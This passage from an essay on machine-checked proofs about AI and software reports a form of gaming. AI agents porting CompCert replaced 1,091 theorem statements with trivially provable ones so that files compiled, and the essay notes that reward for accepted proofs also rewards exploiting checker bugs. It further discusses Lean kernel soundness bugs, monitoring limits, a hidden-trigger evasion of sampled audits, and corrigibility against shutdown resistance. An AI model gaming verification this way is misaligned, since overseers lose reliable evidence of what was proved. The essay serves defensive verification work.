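The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work, so the first column is less reliable than the other two. Even so, the gap is too wide for lenient marking to explain.

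CLEVER's scoring has two further faults that better references wouldn't fix. One is that an English description often has several reasonable readings. A function that returns "the largest number in a list" could return 0 or report an error for an empty list, and CLEVER would reject whichever reading its reference didn't use. When Claude wrote up to four readings for each of the 105 problems it hadn't yet matched, it produced 290 specifications, of which 15 matched. Many of the others could not have matched, because the reference was wrong.

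If the reference is impossible to satisfy, the scoring can even accept an AI specification that is just as useless. Suppose the reference requires a number to be both even and odd, and the AI's specification requires it to be smaller than itself. No number satisfies either one, so the two are logically equivalent, and Lean will accept a proof that they are.

These results change the claim about which work is scarce. AI agents found faults in references that people had written. For small functions with a clear description and a few examples, AI now writes specifications about as well as people do, and perhaps better. But it can't settle what should happen with an empty list when the person asking hasn't decided. A large system involves thousands of such choices, and someone who knows what the system is for has to make them or at least notice them.

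### Three ways to prove the wrong statement

A toy cipher shows how Lean can accept a theorem that doesn't mean what its author intended. The message and the key are one bit each. The message is secret if, whatever bit an eavesdropper sees, either message could have produced it under some key. (This ignores the chance that some keys are likelier than others, so even the correct definition is only a rough one.)

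```lean
def enc (_key msg : Bool) : Bool := msg   -- broken: sends the message as it is

def Secret (e : Bool → Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ key msg other, ∃ key', e key' other = e key msg

-- a premise that is never true
theorem vacuous (h : ∀ key : Bool, key = true) : Secret enc :=
  absurd (h false) (by decide)

-- a conclusion that is too weak
theorem weakened : ∀ key msg, ∃ key', enc key' msg = enc key msg :=
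  fun key _ => ⟨key, rfl⟩

-- a term with the wrong definition
def wire (key _msg : Bool) : Bool := key  -- should be: enc key msg
theorem misdefined : Secret wire := fun key _ _ => ⟨key, rfl⟩
```

The function `enc` doesn't encrypt anything, and all three theorems are valid.

The conclusion of `vacuous` is right, but its premise is that every key is `true`. Since `false` is also a key, the premise is contradictory and anything follows from it. The author may have meant only that the key in use is `true`. In a real project, such a contradiction is usually harder to see because it tends to be spread over several assumptions that each look harmless. Li's continuity axiom was a similar mistake, since only a completely indifferent agent could satisfy it.

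`weakened` omits the variable `other`. The theorem now states that the message that was sent could have produced what the eavesdropper saw, which is true of any cipher. The most extreme weakening is to replace a statement with `True`, which takes one word to prove in Lean. During the CompCert port, agents did this to 1,091 theorem statements. The files still compiled, and Wang and colleagues found the replacements only because they had other agents compare the translation with the Rocq original before the main proof work began.

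The fault is in `wire`, which should describe what travels over the network but returns the key and ignores the message. `Secret` and the statement of `misdefined` both look right, so a reader who checked only the theorem would miss the fault. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) reports a real case from rate-distortion theory, the study of how far data can be compressed if some loss is acceptable. Part of the main theorem needed a strict definition of achieving a given compression rate, but the AI used a weaker one that was also in the project. Lean accepted the result because the theorem is also true with the weaker definition.

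### Ways to check a specification

One precaution is to stop the AI from changing the statement while it looks for a proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) freezes the text of the theorem and uses a tool called Comparator to reject a finished file that still has gaps or uses axioms outside an approved list. *AXLE* (2026) describes a service that compares a file of intended statements with a file of candidate proofs, and accepts the proofs only if the statements match. Both methods would prevent an agent from swapping `Secret enc` for something easier, but they wouldn't help if the intended statement was wrong from the start, as it was for the 1,091 statements that agents had mistranslated.

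For that, people need to test the statement itself. A good definition of secrecy should accept a cipher that works and reject one that doesn't:

```lean
theorem xor_passes : Secret Bool.xor := by unfold Secret; decide
theorem enc_fails  : ¬ Secret enc :=
  fun h => absurd (h true true false) (by decide)
```

`Bool.xor` flips the message when the key is `true`, so an eavesdropper who sees a 1 can't tell whether it was a 1 or a flipped 0. The two theorems show that some encryption functions satisfy `Secret` and others don't. The weakened condition would fail this test because `enc` satisfies it. DeepMind's two reintroduced bugs served the same purpose on a much larger scale.

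Each of the other two mistakes needs its own test. The author can expose the empty premise in `vacuous` by trying to construct a case in which it holds, since no such case exists. Running `wire` on one example is enough to expose its mistake. With the key `true` and the message `false`, it returns `true`, although the broken cipher sends `false`.

As a related check, some AI provers try to prove a statement's negation when they can't prove the statement itself. If they succeed, the program or the specification is wrong. This check catches only false statements, so it would not flag any of the three theorems about the toy cipher, which are all true.

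Independent translations can expose a misreading that one author would repeat in every test. Two people, or two models, separately formalise the same English description, then try to prove that the results agree. The CLEVER audit shows how to interpret the outcome. A failed match points to an ambiguity or a mistake, although it doesn't show on which side. A successful match is weaker evidence, since both versions may contain the same error or be impossible to satisfy. Two copies of the same model are also likely to misread a sentence in the same way.

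People can compare a new specification against an older version of the system if one exists, but most new specifications have no older version. The CompCert project did 11 broad rounds of review and also ran the Rocq and Lean versions of 202 functions on 37.4 million inputs, and the results were identical.

Somebody has to read the specification, but they can skip the lemmas and proofs, because the kernel has checked them and the theorem's meaning doesn't depend on them. The reader can start from the final theorem and look up every definition its statement mentions, then every definition those mention, and so on. For `misdefined`, the definitions to read are `Secret` and `wire`, and the fault is visible in `wire`. A tool can compile this list automatically, but the list for a real system may still be long, and it won't include a property that nobody thought to require.

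This works well when the list is short and familiar, as an example from mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of such a proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and the others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, only a few lines long, so nobody had to rely on the AI's account of what it had proved. Members of the Lean community certified the proof within a day, though no one yet understood it.

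Software rarely comes with a statement like that, and as Cade Metz of *The New York Times* points out, designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use an application. DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri doesn't want AI to write these statements alone. *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, in The Indian Express, quotes him comparing a system that writes both the goals and the proofs to a student taking a test they wrote themselves.

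### Why encryption has a specification

Signal was an unusually good place to begin because its protocol is public and researchers had studied it for years. When Signal added another layer of protection against quantum computers in 2025, it presented the work at two academic conferences and had the verification company Cryspen help check it. According to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*, Signal reruns its formal proofs every time a programmer changes the code.

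Cryptographers have also spent decades agreeing on what "secret" should mean. A standard definition takes the form of a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and shows the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the cipher counts as secure if, for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power,

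|P(attacker wins) − 1/2| ≤ ε

for some tiny ε. Versions of the game for stolen keys let the attacker ask for a key at a chosen moment, with rules about which messages are then fair targets. None of this mentions what the messages say or why anybody wants to read them.

Cryptographers took a long time to find good definitions of security. They learned that early definitions were too weak when somebody broke a cipher that met them. Everybody could see that the message had leaked, so the definition had to change. A specification for a secure messenger can therefore be tested against a long record of failures that nobody disputes.

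The goal "act in people's interest" has no such record. Suppose an AI system helps a family decide whether an elderly father should move into a care home. He wants to stay in his house, his daughter is worn out from looking after him, and his doctor is worried about falls. Whatever the system recommends, reasonable people will disagree about whether it acted in the family's interest, so we can't use the case to show that a proposed definition is too weak or too strong. The referee in the encryption game can check the attacker's guess because it knows which message was encrypted, but nobody has equivalent information about the family.

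## The Lean kernel bugs of 2026 and what a checked proof still assumes

Every Lean proof about an AI system, whether it concerns a spending limit or Signal's encryption, depends on Lean's kernel rejecting invalid proofs. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed several faults that could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement can be proved. AI models helped find at least five of them. In November, Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians had to decide how far to trust the software.

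### The faults fixed between July and September

A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, such as tactics, which run while Lean processes the file and build definitions or proofs. Anyone who opens a stranger's Lean file therefore runs its code as well as checking its proofs.

The first fix came on 22 July, in version 4.32.1, for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel should reject any definition that contains loose variables, but it didn't check one kind of definition for them. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the fault, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

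Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day as version 4.32.2.

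Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When a user defines certain complicated data types, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type to help check the definition. In some cases, part of the original definition had no counterpart in the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked that part. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

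Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but Kumar's copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the false proof also exploited. Nanoda's developers had just fixed that bug after a report from Jeremy Chen. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that several people found bugs in the same weeks because models had become good enough to find them.

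The search for similar mistakes continued. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 changes to the kernel. Apart from the two July fixes, they include three more soundness bugs and one possible one. Version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September with fixes for three faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported, using the company's internal models. In general terms, Lean's notes describe them as follows:

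- The kernel stored the results of past comparisons between terms and chained them together. Because its comparison test sometimes fails to recognise equal terms, the answer to one question could depend on which questions came before it.
- When the kernel couldn't work out whether a term was a statement, it assumed that the term was not one, when it should have rejected it. This switched off a safeguard.
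- A counter that records how many parts of a program are using an object could overflow, after which the program might reuse memory that was still in use. This fault was in the *runtime*, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. The official kernel uses the runtime too.

All three faults required deliberately constructed input, so a team that checked only its own proofs was at little risk. The risk is greater when an AI writes the proofs, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding inputs like these. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI can't get a false proof past the checker, but their argument depends on the checker being correct, and Lean's was faulty for part of 2026.

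### Several kernels and an exported proof

Lean's developers recommend the comparator tool for proofs that might be dishonest. Comparator compares statements and axioms, and it works from an exported copy of the proof, which keeps untrusted metaprograms away from the kernel. This protected its users from the fault fixed on 22 July, but not from the one behind the Collatz disproof, because the export still contained the faulty definition.

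The defence against that kind of fault is to check the export with a second kernel. As Lean's slides from June 2026 point out, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The year's faults show how independent two of these kernels are:

| Fault in the official system | nanoda (written in Rust) | lean4lean (written in Lean) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type | Not affected, though an old version had a different bug | Affected |
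| Chained comparisons | Rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built | Not reported |
| Wrong answer about what is a statement | Affected | Probably not affected |
| Overflowing counter | Not affected | Not reported, but it runs on the same runtime |

In each case, at least one other kernel would probably have rejected the false proof, provided the user had a current version. But each of the other kernels shared at least one fault with the official kernel. Lean4lean had the July fault because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel. Checking a proof with two kernels therefore gives less protection than it would if their bugs were unrelated.

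After the July faults, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing. A public site, Lean's Kernel Arena, now runs kernels written in Rust, Lean, assembly and other languages on almost 250 test cases. Some are valid proofs that a kernel should accept, and others are invalid proofs that it should reject.

The official kernel now also verifies the computation rules it generates for each new data type, and it limits the numbers it calculates to 128 megabytes. Lean can no longer be built with old versions of the arithmetic library GMP, whose bugs could in rare cases have made results unsound. These changes don't show that the kernel is free of faults. Some of the models that found the faults are newer than the code they were testing, and later models may find more.

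### The check of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge's proof resembled the Collatz disproof in that an AI helped write it, Lean's kernel accepted it, and it settled a famous question. It had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and people had to find out within days whether it was another exploit.

They first checked the theorem's statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that it matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and that reviewers used two separate comparison tools to rule out an easier substitute. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who kept a public record of the checks, found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*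 (2026), he also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of a formal statement, because a subtly wrong version would probably not imply all of them.

Reviewers next addressed the possibility of malicious code by running the checkers on an inert export, separate from the original source files. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that someone rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got the same 61.5-billion-byte file, byte for byte.

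Several kernels then checked the proof. Nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes, and a kernel called con-leche accepted it in just over 3 minutes. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five needed a second run with a higher step limit. The official kernel had accepted each file separately but was still checking the complete export as of 22 November.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof. The communities also mention that con-leche and another kernel, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof. A formal proof of this kind rules out ordinary programming mistakes like those Lean's developers fixed in the summer, at least in the part of the kernel it covers. By Gödel's second theorem,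 it still has to assume more than the logic that the kernel implements.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that using several kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The summer's faults show that this is too optimistic for any particular pair. But the Riemann proof could be wrong only if it exploited a fault in every kernel that accepted it, including one with a proof of soundness, whereas the Collatz disproof had to exploit faults in only two kernels, one of them out of date.

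### Kernel, runtime and specification in lean-zip

A sound kernel guarantees that the theorems are true. Someone who runs a verified program also needs the program to behave as the theorems describe and the theorems to cover whatever could go wrong. An April 2026 experiment with a file-compression library shows how these requirements differ.

Ten AI agents had written the library, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original:

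decompress(compress(data)) = data

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. The author gave the job to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times.

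They found no memory faults in the library's own Lean code, but they found two problems elsewhere. The absence of memory faults is a strong result because compression software in C has had them for decades.

One was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the calculation of the block's size could overflow and produce a small number. The program then received a tiny block and wrote far more data into it than it could hold. The theorem about lean-zip was still true, but it applied to Lean's mathematical definition of the program, not to the compiled code that the processor runs, which calls the runtime.

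The other problem was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. A file can list its contents as exabytes of data, and the library tried to reserve that much memory without checking the listed size against the size of the file, so it crashed. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The theorem above wouldn't have helped, because it only covers data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can build a file by other means. The theorem alone doesn't even require compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

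Researchers who tested the CompCert compiler with random programs in 2011 found the same pattern. They found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified stages. The faults that remain in verified software tend to be in the parts just beyond what the proofs cover.

A fault outside the kernel can also affect a proof if the user lets the proof rely on compiled code. Lean can run such code as a proof step, which is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports using GPT-5.6 to find a string function for which Lean's definition and the compiled code gave different answers on some extreme inputs. Its researchers used both answers to derive a contradiction, and from that a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalisation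 has 13 million lines. The kernel worked correctly. It had accepted an axiom stating that the compiled answer was right, and `#print axioms` listed that axiom. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses no such axiom, so it can't depend on a fault of this kind.

### Four assumptions behind a safety proof

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, sort the things that a safety proof takes for granted into four conditions. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given input x, has done something forbidden within s steps. Anyone can check this for particular values by running P for s steps. The program is safe if

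∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

that is, if no input leads to a violation after any number of steps. A machine-checked proof of this formula makes a deployed system safe only if all four conditions in the table hold.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | The checker accepts something that isn't a proof | The Collatz disproof |
| The logic is consistent | A false statement can have a genuine proof | None known for Lean's logic |
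| The definitions are adequate | The theorem is true but is about something else | Li's deference principle, which ranked options the wrong way round |
| The model matches the deployed system | The model is safe but the machine isn't | Rowhammer attacks on computer memory |

The second condition is only that the logic be free of contradictions. Kang and Kim show that this is enough for a safety theorem, although for most theorems people need the logic to prove only true statements. Suppose the logic proved that P is safe, but P had a violation on input 7 after 200 steps. Calculating those 200 steps would give a proof, in the same logic, that the violation occurs. The logic would then prove both that P is safe and that it isn't, which a consistent logic can't do.

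Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals is. This assumption covers every Lean proof, so examining it benefits all of them, as does work on the kernel.

Kang and Kim think definitions can also be shared this way. That works for mathematics, where thousands of people use Mathlib's definition of a prime number and would notice a mistake. It works less well for AI goals, because each new system tends to need its own definition of what it must not do, and at first only the system's designers will have read that definition.

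The fourth condition has no counterpart in pure mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is about a mathematical function, which has no physical copy that might differ from it. For a deployed system, people have to check the match afresh each time, and an attacker can look for any difference they missed. The runtime fault in lean-zip is an example, since in the model a block of memory could never be too small.

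Replacing the official kernel with a verified one would be worthwhile for a safety proof, but it would not help satisfy the last two conditions.

### Why no program can sort the safe from the unsafe

Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no general tool can determine whether any given program is safe, so engineers cannot use one to avoid writing a proof for each system.

Turing's result is usually stated in terms of the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a tool H always answered this correctly. We could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's answer, running forever if the answer is that D will stop, and stopping if the answer is that it won't. H would be wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

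A tool that detected unsafe programs would solve the halting problem, as Kang and Kim show. Take any program M, and take a program Q that is known to be unsafe, such as one that drives a robot down a staircase. Build a new program that does the following:

1. Simulate M, without moving the robot.
2. If the simulation stops, run Q.

If M eventually stops, the robot goes down the stairs, so the new program is unsafe. If M runs forever, the robot never moves, so the new program is safe. A tool that could determine whether the new program is safe would therefore also determine whether M stops. The argument works whenever an unsafe program Q exists, simulating M does no harm, and the simulation doesn't prevent Q from doing its damage afterwards.

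Textbooks use the same construction to prove *Rice's theorem*, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether the function a program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Kang and Kim don't rely on Rice's theorem, because safety usually depends on what a program does while it runs. Two robot controllers could compute the same final answer even if one drove its robot through a flower bed on the way.

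A single run that goes wrong is enough to show that a program is unsafe. Logicians call such "there exists" claims Σ₁. A claim that a program is safe is about every run, which makes it Π₁, and successful tests can establish it only if they are known to cover every possible run.

A better AI finds more attacks in the same time, but a failed search still doesn't prove a program safe. Suppose an AI proposes possible attacks on a program, a checker tries each one, and the search ends after a number of attempts that can be calculated in advance. Any attack the search finds proves the program unsafe, but the search must fail to find any attack for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it failed for only finitely many, combining the search with a table of those programs would give the general tool that Turing ruled out.

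Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state that a program can reach. But a memory of n bits has up to 2ⁿ states, and even a small chip has far too many to examine one at a time. Finite memory therefore helps little in practice unless a proof can cover many states at once.

### A proof by invariant

Turing's result rules out a single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it is safe. We can still prove that a particular program is safe, most easily if its designers wrote it with the proof in mind.

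Consider a robot that must never run out of power away from its charger. Let d be its distance from the charger in steps, and let b be the number of steps its battery can still support. The robot starts at the charger. Its program lets it take a step away from the charger only if b ≥ d + 2. Otherwise it must take a step back, or recharge if it is already there. The proof uses the invariant

b ≥ d

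which means that the robot always has enough power to get home. It has three parts:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** The robot is at the charger, so d = 0, and b can't be less than 0.
2. **Every move preserves it.** A step away changes b to b − 1 and d to d + 1. Since b was at least d + 2, the new values still satisfy b − 1 ≥ d + 1. A step back reduces both numbers by 1, so b − 1 ≥ d − 1. Recharging only raises b.
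3. **It rules out a violation.** If b = 0, then d can't be more than 0, so the robot is at the charger.

By induction, the robot never gets stranded, however long it runs and whichever permitted moves it chooses. Each part of the proof concerns a single state or a single move, so there is no need to trace a complete run.

The designers wanted "the robot isn't stranded", but that property alone fails in the second part. A robot with one step of power left, five steps from home, isn't stranded yet but will be after its next move. The proof needs a stronger invariant, a property that every move preserves, and finding one can take ingenuity or a long search. Some safe programs have no proof at all in a given logic. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that its safety proof exists before they deploy it, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards.

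### Nayebi's ordered utilities for a corrigible agent

Most of the limits proved so far concern what a system does to the world. A designer may also want to prove that people can still correct the system when its goal turns out to be wrong. An agent that permits such correction is called *corrigible*. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and two co-authors listed five requirements for corrigibility. The agent must shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, build only successors that meet the same requirements, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

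Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a utility function with these requirements built in. The setting is a game with one round. The assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅:

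| Term | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ Deference | 1 if the assistant proposes and waits, −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off | −1 to 1 |
| U₂ Switch access | Any change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃ Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 |
| U₄ Low impact | Any change in its ability to achieve a range of other goals | −1 to 0 |
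| U₅ Task | How useful the result is | −B to B |

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the safety terms. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 100, 30, 10, 5 and 1. An assistant that acts without asking loses 200 points on the first term. The other four terms can make up at most 30 + 20 + 5 + 2 = 57, so the assistant always asks. Lying loses it 20 points, while doing the task better can gain it at most 2.

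The theorem shows that the utility function has the consequences Nayebi wanted, but the definitions leave some gaps. Truthfulness requires only that every message be true, so an assistant gets full marks if it says nothing or misleads people with carefully chosen facts. Asking for approval helps only if the person giving it pays attention. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good, and that a beneficial one can fail to be corrigible. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that they switch the assistant off whenever they should expect its action to do worse than shutdown.

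A second theorem covers several rounds and an agent that has learned the five terms imperfectly. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But the conditions are much more restrictive than they look. Later rewards count for less by a factor of γ per round, and each safety margin has to be greater than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ / (1 − γ)

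The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, which is the smallest of the first four weights and so less than a quarter of the sum in brackets. Both facts can hold only if γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. Designers usually choose a γ just below 1. With γ below 1/9, the limit on the probability also includes a factor that exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the agent's errors would have to be extremely small for the limit to be useful. A better proof might relax these conditions, but the current theorem covers only very short-sighted agents.

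Nayebi also asks what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. An argument like the one about the robot and the stairs shows that no program can decide, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Nayebi therefore limits the question to a fixed number of steps and argues that a randomised test can then answer it in a reasonable time. The test can also keep the agent's weights and its users' data private, because an auditor learns only whether the agent passed.

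Nayebi's bounded result counts an agent as safe if its probability of breaking the rules within the period is exactly zero, but sampling can't distinguish zero from a very small probability. An attacker could make the agent misbehave only when a particular 40-digit number comes up at random, and no realistic number of trials would reveal it. A million clean trials would support an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the probability of a violation. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't prove that violations are impossible.

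The alternative is to allow only agents simple enough to verify. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept this restriction and prefers statistical guarantees combined with monitoring. Kang and Kim, by contrast, advise designing for proof. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the restriction applies only to the software around the agent, such as a rule that sends every proposed action to a person.
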